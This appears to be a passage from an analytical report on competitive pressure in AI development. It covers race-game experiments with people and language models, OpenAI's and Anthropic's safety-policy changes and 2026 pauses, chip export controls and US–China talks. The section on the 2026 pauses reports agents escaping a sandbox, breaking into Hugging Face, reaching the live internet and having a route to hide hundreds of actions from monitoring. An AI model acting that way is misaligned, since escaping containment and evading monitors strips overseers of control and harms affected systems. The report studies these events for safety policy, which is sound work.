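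The evidence that participants copied their opponents is also inconclusive. An opponent's move is partly a reply to the participant's own earlier moves, so the regression can't separate cause from effect. The copying may also be ordinary reciprocity. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people copy each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game about cooperation that involves no race.

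Economists have varied the competition in other experiments, mostly simple contests for a prize. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise that research as showing that people often take more risk when the winner gets a larger share or when their chance of winning is low, though the effect depends on the details of the contest. These experiments are better evidence that competition can encourage risk-taking, but they rarely involve a repeated race in which risky moves speed up progress and add to the danger.

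The winner also bore all of the risk. A setback cost them at most a few pounds, whereas an accident with a self-modifying agent could hurt people who had no part in building it. Participants might have been more or less careful if a stranger's money had been at risk, and the experiment does not show which.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game in August, with each model playing both companies. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models, compared with 56% for humans. The paper's full title refers to frontier models, but several of the seven are small and cheap.

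The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for the five models with published figures at each risk level. It also includes the 2026 human results, counted from the second round, and the prediction of a simulation in which players gradually adopt whichever strategy earns more.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
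|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Simulation | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The simulation predicted that unsafe play would almost disappear when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, but in the experiment with people it didn't change. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the human results best when they made the simulated players much more random. Claude Opus 5, which isn't in the table, behaved more like the original simulation. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

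People also played in more varied ways than any one model. Pham and colleagues used a program to sort 760 players by their moves and positions in the first five rounds, and found 11 common patterns. People appeared in all 11, while nearly all the Claude players fell into two. An experiment that used copies of one model in place of people would therefore miss much of this variety, even if the averages matched.

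It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. Its choices also depended on the story used to present the game. It never chose Unsafe when the prompt described a technology race, but chose it up to about a third of the time under other stories with identical rules.

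For most models, instructions had a much larger effect than the maximum risk did. The researchers told the models how much risk the company's executive liked, on a six-level scale that started at cautious. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played. The two measures are not equivalent, because a person's score describes an existing attitude, while the models were told how to act. But the results suggest that if companies let agents make decisions in a real race, the wording of the agents' instructions could matter a great deal.

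Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two of the models.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of companies, but these races are a poor test of whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In each round, the companies divide a fixed benefit of 4 points, and each company gives up 1 point to work safely. If all the companies choose Safe, each earns 0.33 points with three companies, nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. Adding companies therefore also made safe work unprofitable. The longer prompts may have affected the models too, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies.

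### Role-play with experts

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies, and a game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, in secret if it wishes. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by judgment and partly by rolling dice.

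*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In these games, companies almost always began to race when their research was public. They often told governments that safety was important while neglecting it themselves. The few agreements to slow down or develop AI together commonly broke down when a team cheated. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over safety concerns, though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

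The study is weak evidence about real companies. It consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and most of their findings are impressions such as "often" or "in quite a few games", not counts. They also designed the rules so that companies would race unless governments acted, so it is unsurprising that races were frequent.

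The refusal to delay is more interesting, because many of the players knew and cared about AI risk. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. However, deploying a dangerous system in a game harms nobody, and teams often faced that decision on the final turn, when waiting meant giving up the chance to win. Players may also have been acting the way they expected a company to act. If so, their choices show what people who worry about AI races believe about companies, but are not independent evidence that the belief is correct.

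### What a better experiment would vary

A better experiment would randomly assign participants to different levels of competition and run all the versions at once. One group could race against a rival, as in the 2026 study. A second could play alone against a hidden target, which the computer would draw from the distances rivals covered in the first group. Speed would be worth about as much to both groups, so a difference between them would suggest having a human rival matters in itself. A third could play alone for a prize that didn't depend on speed, which would show how much of the unsafe play came from the pressure to be fast.

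To reliably detect a difference of five percentage points in unsafe play, such a study would need roughly 370 people in each group, about three times as many as Fernández Domingos and Han had. This estimate is based on the variation among participants in 2026.

Researchers could also assign head starts at random, so that participants would be behind by chance rather than because of their own earlier choices. The setback would have to apply to losers as well as winners, so that trailing players could no longer take risks without consequence. To find out how people treat risks to others, researchers could have some setbacks cancel a payment to a stranger or a charity instead of the player's own earnings.

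To test the effect of more rivals, researchers would have to keep the pay for safe work the same however many companies took part. They could then test whether cost changes safety by varying an entry fee and letting participants decide whether to pay it. They would compare races among the few who entered at a high fee with races among the many who entered at a low one. They would also need races of the same sizes with randomly chosen players, because people willing to pay a high fee may be unusually keen on risk.

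## What AI companies have done under competition

AI companies have far more at stake in their safety decisions than players in an experiment, but outsiders rarely learn all of their reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made parts of their safety policies depend on what competitors do. In 2026 both companies also chose to delay training or releases, which a simple race model would not predict for closely matched rivals.

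### Competitor clauses in safety policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for doing so. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

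Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day. The clause's effect depends largely on how OpenAI would judge overall risk. If a rival's unguarded model already helps people break into computers, an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead, so OpenAI would add little harm by relaxing its refusal. This reasoning is weaker for agents that escape their developer's control, because a second badly contained agent adds danger however careless the first developer was.

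The clause may not last. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, after its model GPT-6 Astra came close to the critical threshold for hacking skills. By early December, the company had apparently not published a new version.

Anthropic's change went further. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy set out safeguards for each level of capability and committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the duty to delay depends on where competitors stand.

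| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every close competitor can make such an argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Neither of these | No commitment to delay |

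A single careless rival therefore releases Anthropic from the commitment, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead. Uncertainty about rivals also releases it, because both commitments require good evidence about other companies. This resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, even when neither commitment requires it, and the July version adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

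These commitments apply only to models that meet Anthropic's definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

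METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace is just below that threshold, and its margin of error includes a doubling. In July, Anthropic also revised the threshold so that constant or slowing progress does not meet it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company reasons that a constant pace is not a sign of runaway self-improvement. But under this revision, AI could be doing a great deal of the research before the commitments apply.

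### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for loosening its safety commitment. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company acted in anticipation of pressure rather than in response to a particular careless release. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

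Anthropic may have had reasons for rewriting its policy other than the one it gave. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. A policy that depends on a threshold nobody can measure reliably needs changing whatever competitors do. But a commitment to pause doesn't restrict a company until a model gets close to the threshold, and Anthropic dropped the commitment just as its models were getting close.

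The old commitment was also weaker than many readers thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the commitment was binding. Competition evidently contributed to the change, but these documents don't show whether Anthropic would have kept the commitment without rivals.

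### Reports of less testing

There is less evidence that companies have cut safety work itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports in early 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which it had held back for six months. The framework OpenAI published soon afterwards relies on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automation could explain the shorter reviews without any cut in safety work, because a company can run the same number of tests much faster by machine.

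The length of testing is a poor measure of care. Better evidence would be whether OpenAI dropped tests it had planned, or set a launch date before it had the results. GPT-4 is also a difficult baseline, because a developer that releases a modest update every few months may reasonably spend less time testing each one. However, many small updates can add up to a large change that no single review examines.

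It is also unclear whether OpenAI has disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that it had done so in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if OpenAI did reorganise the team, the number of people doing the work matters more than which team they belong to.

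### Competition as a reason to automate research

Competition could also lead companies to build riskier kinds of AI, including systems that improve themselves. The most direct statement of this motive is the warning to investors in Anthropic's prospectus, as thezvi interprets it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a related argument about staying ahead in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company leads others to copy its safety practices, partly through recruitment. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in it. Competition for staff could increase safety work in this way, though the only evidence Amodei offers is his own experience.

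He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. He argues that this is not worthwhile if even the best practices are inadequate.

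These are arguments for being at the frontier, and only the prospectus connects rivalry directly to self-improvement. A company would have reason to automate research even without rivals, since it could save on salaries and get useful results sooner. Competition adds a reason to do it quickly, because a company that waits until it understands its research agents better may fall behind its rivals.

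### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic then took several steps that slowed their own work.

| Step | Reason the company gave | State by early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused frontier training, August | An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it | Over |
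| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | A research model had gained limited internet access | Over; training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet its safety standards | Still listed as held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model | A higher standard of safety | Planned for January, possibly later |
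| Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models | Safety and security had to keep up with development | In force on 30 November |
| Anthropic set a 14-day wait before new models work on their successors | To limit the speed of self-improvement | Announced on 30 November |

OpenAI's training pauses were short. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first on 18 August, and the company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. The second lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between machines and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training.

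OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". If half of its $50 billion compute commitment for 2026 went to research, 11 days of research computing would be worth about $750 million. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because the pause covered only the most capable models and OpenAI could use idle chips for other work. But losing time also matters when rivals keep training.

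Some of the added safety work is an ongoing expense. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, so a rival that skipped such monitoring could do about a fifth more work with the same chips. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

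Outsiders can't yet confirm how well the repairs worked. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

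In a longer delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for part of the lost time. The amount of continuing research could be large, because final training runs take up only a small part of known research budgets, so a developer can postpone one and keep most of its research going.

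### What a 14-day wait would change

Of these steps, only Anthropic's waiting period directly restricts self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out that Amodei's essay announces a 14-day wait but recommends 60 to 90 days. He says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Burtsev's model of self-improvement gives a rough idea of the difference. With a reproduction number of 1.5, an advantage doubles in about 1.7 cycles. If the wait adds to the length of each cycle, the doubling times are as follows.

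| Length of a cycle before the wait | Doubling time with no wait | With 14 days | With 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 308 days | 332 days | 410 days |
| 60 days | 103 days | 127 days | 205 days |
| 20 days | 34 days | 58 days | 137 days |

A two-week wait adds little to a six-month cycle, but it would slow development substantially if automation shortened the cycle to a few weeks. As long as the company observes the wait, it also rules out Ord's most extreme scenarios, which require cycles to shrink towards zero. The true slowdown would be smaller than the table shows, because older models can keep doing research during the wait.

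Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, or about one every five weeks. At that rate, if each new model had to wait 14 days before doing research, it would have about three weeks to work before the next one arrived. With a 60-day wait, a newer model would always arrive before the previous one could start. Anthropic has therefore adopted the 14-day wait, which it can keep without slowing down much, and has asked for the 60-day wait to be a rule for everyone.

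### Calls for shared rules

Amodei proposed three steps in September in his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Second, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic took the first step on its own, and METR began working inside the company. A White House accord later recommended similar measures to the industry. Amodei still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

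OpenAI also appealed for a slower AI race, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported on 9 September in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed at a staff meeting a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. By October, OpenAI was discussing three industry proposals with its employees, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

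The two companies want different kinds of rules. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed auditors could block a dangerous model. OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose standards that developers would set together. These would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and require proof of sufficient safeguards at each new threshold. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

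Such an agreement needs a common measure of progress. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, and has published its own figures. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that it is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's numbers, and that the proposal doesn't say who would verify compliance or set a penalty for breaking the limits. A developer that expected others to cheat would therefore have little reason to slow down.

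Rivals would also learn from perplexity figures who is ahead, and that knowledge makes some races safer and others more dangerous. The figures would not show how careful OpenAI's rivals are, which is what OpenAI complains about.

### Other explanations for the restraint

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, and by October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. After that, carrying on as before could have harmed the company more, through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, than a short pause did. OpenAI could therefore have had reason to pause even under strong competition. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company is willing to give up time, since Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one led to it.

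OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. Siddiqui reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was so high. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing research, because it can sell some of the freed computing power to customers. That doesn't mean the safety reasons were false, but it makes the pause weaker evidence of how much OpenAI would give up for safety.

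Both companies could afford to wait. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its record share sale. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors showed no immediate sign of punishing it, though many things can move a share price in one morning. A start-up that must show progress before its next round of funding might not have the same freedom. OpenAI and Anthropic are only two of the five developers known to have computing power on that scale.

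Leading companies may also have a commercial interest in common rules. A law that made every developer wait 60 days would stop rivals from overtaking a company that already waits, and audit costs would burden small entrants most. However, Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. Both companies' requests are also consistent with the game-theory models, in which developers that would each like to be careful need assurance that the others will be too. Whether the companies want a commercial advantage or that assurance, their public statements would look much the same.

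### How to detect competitive pressure

The best evidence of competition's effect would be a company's testing plans from before a rival's surprise release. If the company then dropped tests or moved up its launch without learning anything new about the risks, competition would be the likely cause. If it were acting on evidence, its decisions should change after test results and incidents, and should sometimes make the rules stricter. Evaluators with an employee's access could compare the plans with what happened, which outsiders can't do from published policies.

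Some comparisons come close to showing how the same company would act without competitors. A developer may have one product with several close rivals and another, equally risky, with none. If it tests the first less thoroughly, differences in management or culture between companies can't explain the gap. Researchers could also check whether a developer tests for longer when it is further ahead.

In January 2027, Anthropic's delay will test whether a company can resist competitive pressure. The company has promised to extend the delay if its safety and security work is not far enough along, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development that month. If a rival pulls ahead before then and Anthropic starts training without meeting its security goals, competition will be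 hard to rule out as the reason. If Anthropic extends the delay while a rival is ahead, that will be strong evidence that a well-funded company can resist the pressure, at least for some months.

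## Rivalry between states and access to computing

Governments also affect who can build self-improving AI, mainly by deciding who may buy the chips. The United States limits China's access to the best AI chips, and in November 2026 it extended those limits to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The limits greatly affect frontier research programmes but have very little effect on someone editing a scaffold. American officials have also cited competition with China as a reason to avoid new rules for AI developers at home.

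### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI counted five developers able to repeat the largest known training run within a month, and all five are American. Estimates by country are older and less complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and others, put about 75% of the computing power in its sample in the United States and 15% in China. The paper counted machines by location, and its sample covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total.

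The location of chips is an imperfect guide to who uses them, because data centres in Southeast Asia have increasingly rented capacity to Chinese customers since American controls began in October 2022. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If a country has 15% of the world's capacity at home and rents a quarter of the computing it uses, it uses 20% of the world's capacity.

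### What the United States restricts

Before November 2026, exporters needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever the chips were going, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, loosened these rules for an older Nvidia chip, the H200, by judging each licence application separately instead of presuming it would refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included a 25% tariff and a cap on Chinese sales at half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

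Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centres than BIS approved. The last column of the table shows how long the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run priced earlier would take on each number of chips, assuming an H200 is about as fast as the chip in that example.

| H200-class chips | Number | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to ship | more than 3.4 million | 4 days |
| BIS had licensed by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | 16 days |
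| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | about 600,000 | 24 days |
| Several large internet companies had each obtained | about 10,000 | 4 years |

The licensing figures come from a House Foreign Affairs Committee report cited in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). Tencent's licensed share was 150,000 chips, enough to finish the run in a little over three months, so the licences would have let at least one Chinese company train at that scale. The Hong Kong figure is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November, Nvidia announced without giving a reason that it had stopped these shipments.

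Two days later, a new BIS rule began requiring exporters to get a licence before supplying any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A cluster of that size could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in five months but would need more than 50 years for the run in the table. Below the threshold, Chinese companies could therefore fine-tune an open-weight model or run agents with edited scaffolds, but not train a frontier model. A cloud company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between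 linked data centres, because they are counted together.

Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exemption for companies with American headquarters. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

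The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of advanced model weights. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

Chinese developers describe chips as a constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Executives have reasons to complain about a rule that raises their costs, but their companies' behaviour supports what they say. The companies have rented computing power abroad, and some appear to have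 used chips that Nvidia is barred from selling in China.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, that could power a million of them, close to Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. The Indian Express also reports a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips. This evidence is indirect and can't show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them in another country.

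Smuggling on this scale would mean that many chips are getting past the controls. It would also mean that Chinese chips are not yet good substitutes, because few buyers would pay a smuggler's price and risk prosecution if they could buy equivalent chips at home. The controls have probably made frontier training more expensive and less predictable for Chinese developers, but not impossible.

The main argument against controls is that they give China a reason to develop its own chips. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Chinese analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) think tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing, and that demand for affordable AI services in China could speed up the move to domestic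 chips. Both could happen, since a country can fall behind for several years while it builds an industry that later makes it independent.

The H200 case suggests that selling China more chips would not now reverse Beijing's policy of promoting domestic ones. Even though the US had approved sales of the H200, Beijing restricted imports and encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, judged that China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The case is much weaker evidence of how the original 2022 controls affected that policy, because nobody knows how hard Beijing would have promoted domestic chips without them. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks that China's chip industry is probably "many years behind", though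 he has an interest in presenting the controls as effective.

Better algorithms may also substitute for computing power. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections to comply with earlier export limits. Its engineers got more out of these chips by writing software that hid much of the delay. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could use them on larger clusters.

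Open-weight models have stayed within several months of the frontier despite the chip controls, and most of the best ones are Chinese. This is evidence against the claim that the controls keep followers from competing, but it does not show how well Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. The shortage could also hold them back more as research is automated, because research agents need chips too.

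Nvidia may find other buyers for the chips it can't sell to data centres with Chinese customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting. If she is right, the controls increase the supply of chips to American developers while reducing it for Chinese ones.

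### Countries without a frontier developer

France's Mistral AI shows how difficult it is to compete from outside the two leading countries, even with access to American chips. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. That would pay for almost three training runs of the size priced earlier, but for less than a third of the $7 billion in yearly research computing that might be needed to support one. Mistral can build agents, fine-tune models and publish weights for others to use, but to run a frontier research programme it would have to raise several times $2 billion every year.

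Public money could reduce the gap. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One site could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in under five months if a single developer had all of it. Sharing it among many universities and companies would give smaller projects more access but would not produce a frontier developer. China has directed public funding to an earlier stage of the supply chain, setting up a state semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. OpenAI alone has committed to spend close to that amount on computing in 2026.

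Smaller countries and companies also depend on open-weight models that others build, and governments could restrict those too. Singh reports that Chinese developers worry about an American ban on their models. Such a ban would do little to stop research inside China, but it could take a cheap starting point away from American builders who modify weights.

### What governments have said about risk

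President Trump has publicly cited rivalry with China as a reason for lighter regulation. When he agreed with President Xi in September to set up an alert system for AI incidents, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes him as saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". These are the clearest official statements that competition with China justifies accepting more risk. He might not regulate even without a rival, because he also opposes regulation on other grounds. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

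Trump's government has accepted voluntary measures. On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and because these measures concern how companies supervise themselves, a company could adopt all of them without limiting how fast it automates its research.

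Trump and Xi agreed in May to open a dialogue on AI between the US and Chinese governments, and officials held the first session in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two leaders agreed on another exchange by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release. This could be the most useful part because, in the race models, information about a rival's precautions can be reassuring, while information about its capability often isn't.

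The alert channel is less developed. Paul Triolo, a China specialist interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a warning. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for alerts. In mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

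Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI exchange planned for that month. The leaders expect to meet again in December. Nothing they have announced would limit the use of AI to develop better AI.

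### The case for keeping a lead

The most safety-conscious argument for racing is that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could later give up part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. This is consistent with the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader chooses as much safety as its lead permits, but a real government may prefer to stay as far ahead as possible.

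Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, raise other objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. It assumes that China would not attack before the United States succeeded, and that the United States could then persuade or force China to accept its rules. A monopoly could also help a dictator take power inside the United States. They argue that the United States could lose a race, that the race could lead to war, and that humanity could lose control of the resulting AI. They expect a race to make loss of control more likely by taking time and money from safety research and by making cooperation harder.

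### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it saw that the rival was about to gain control of superintelligence. It would start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, might attack data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and propose it as a way to keep any one country from dominating, since no government would gain by trying if all expected such sabotage.

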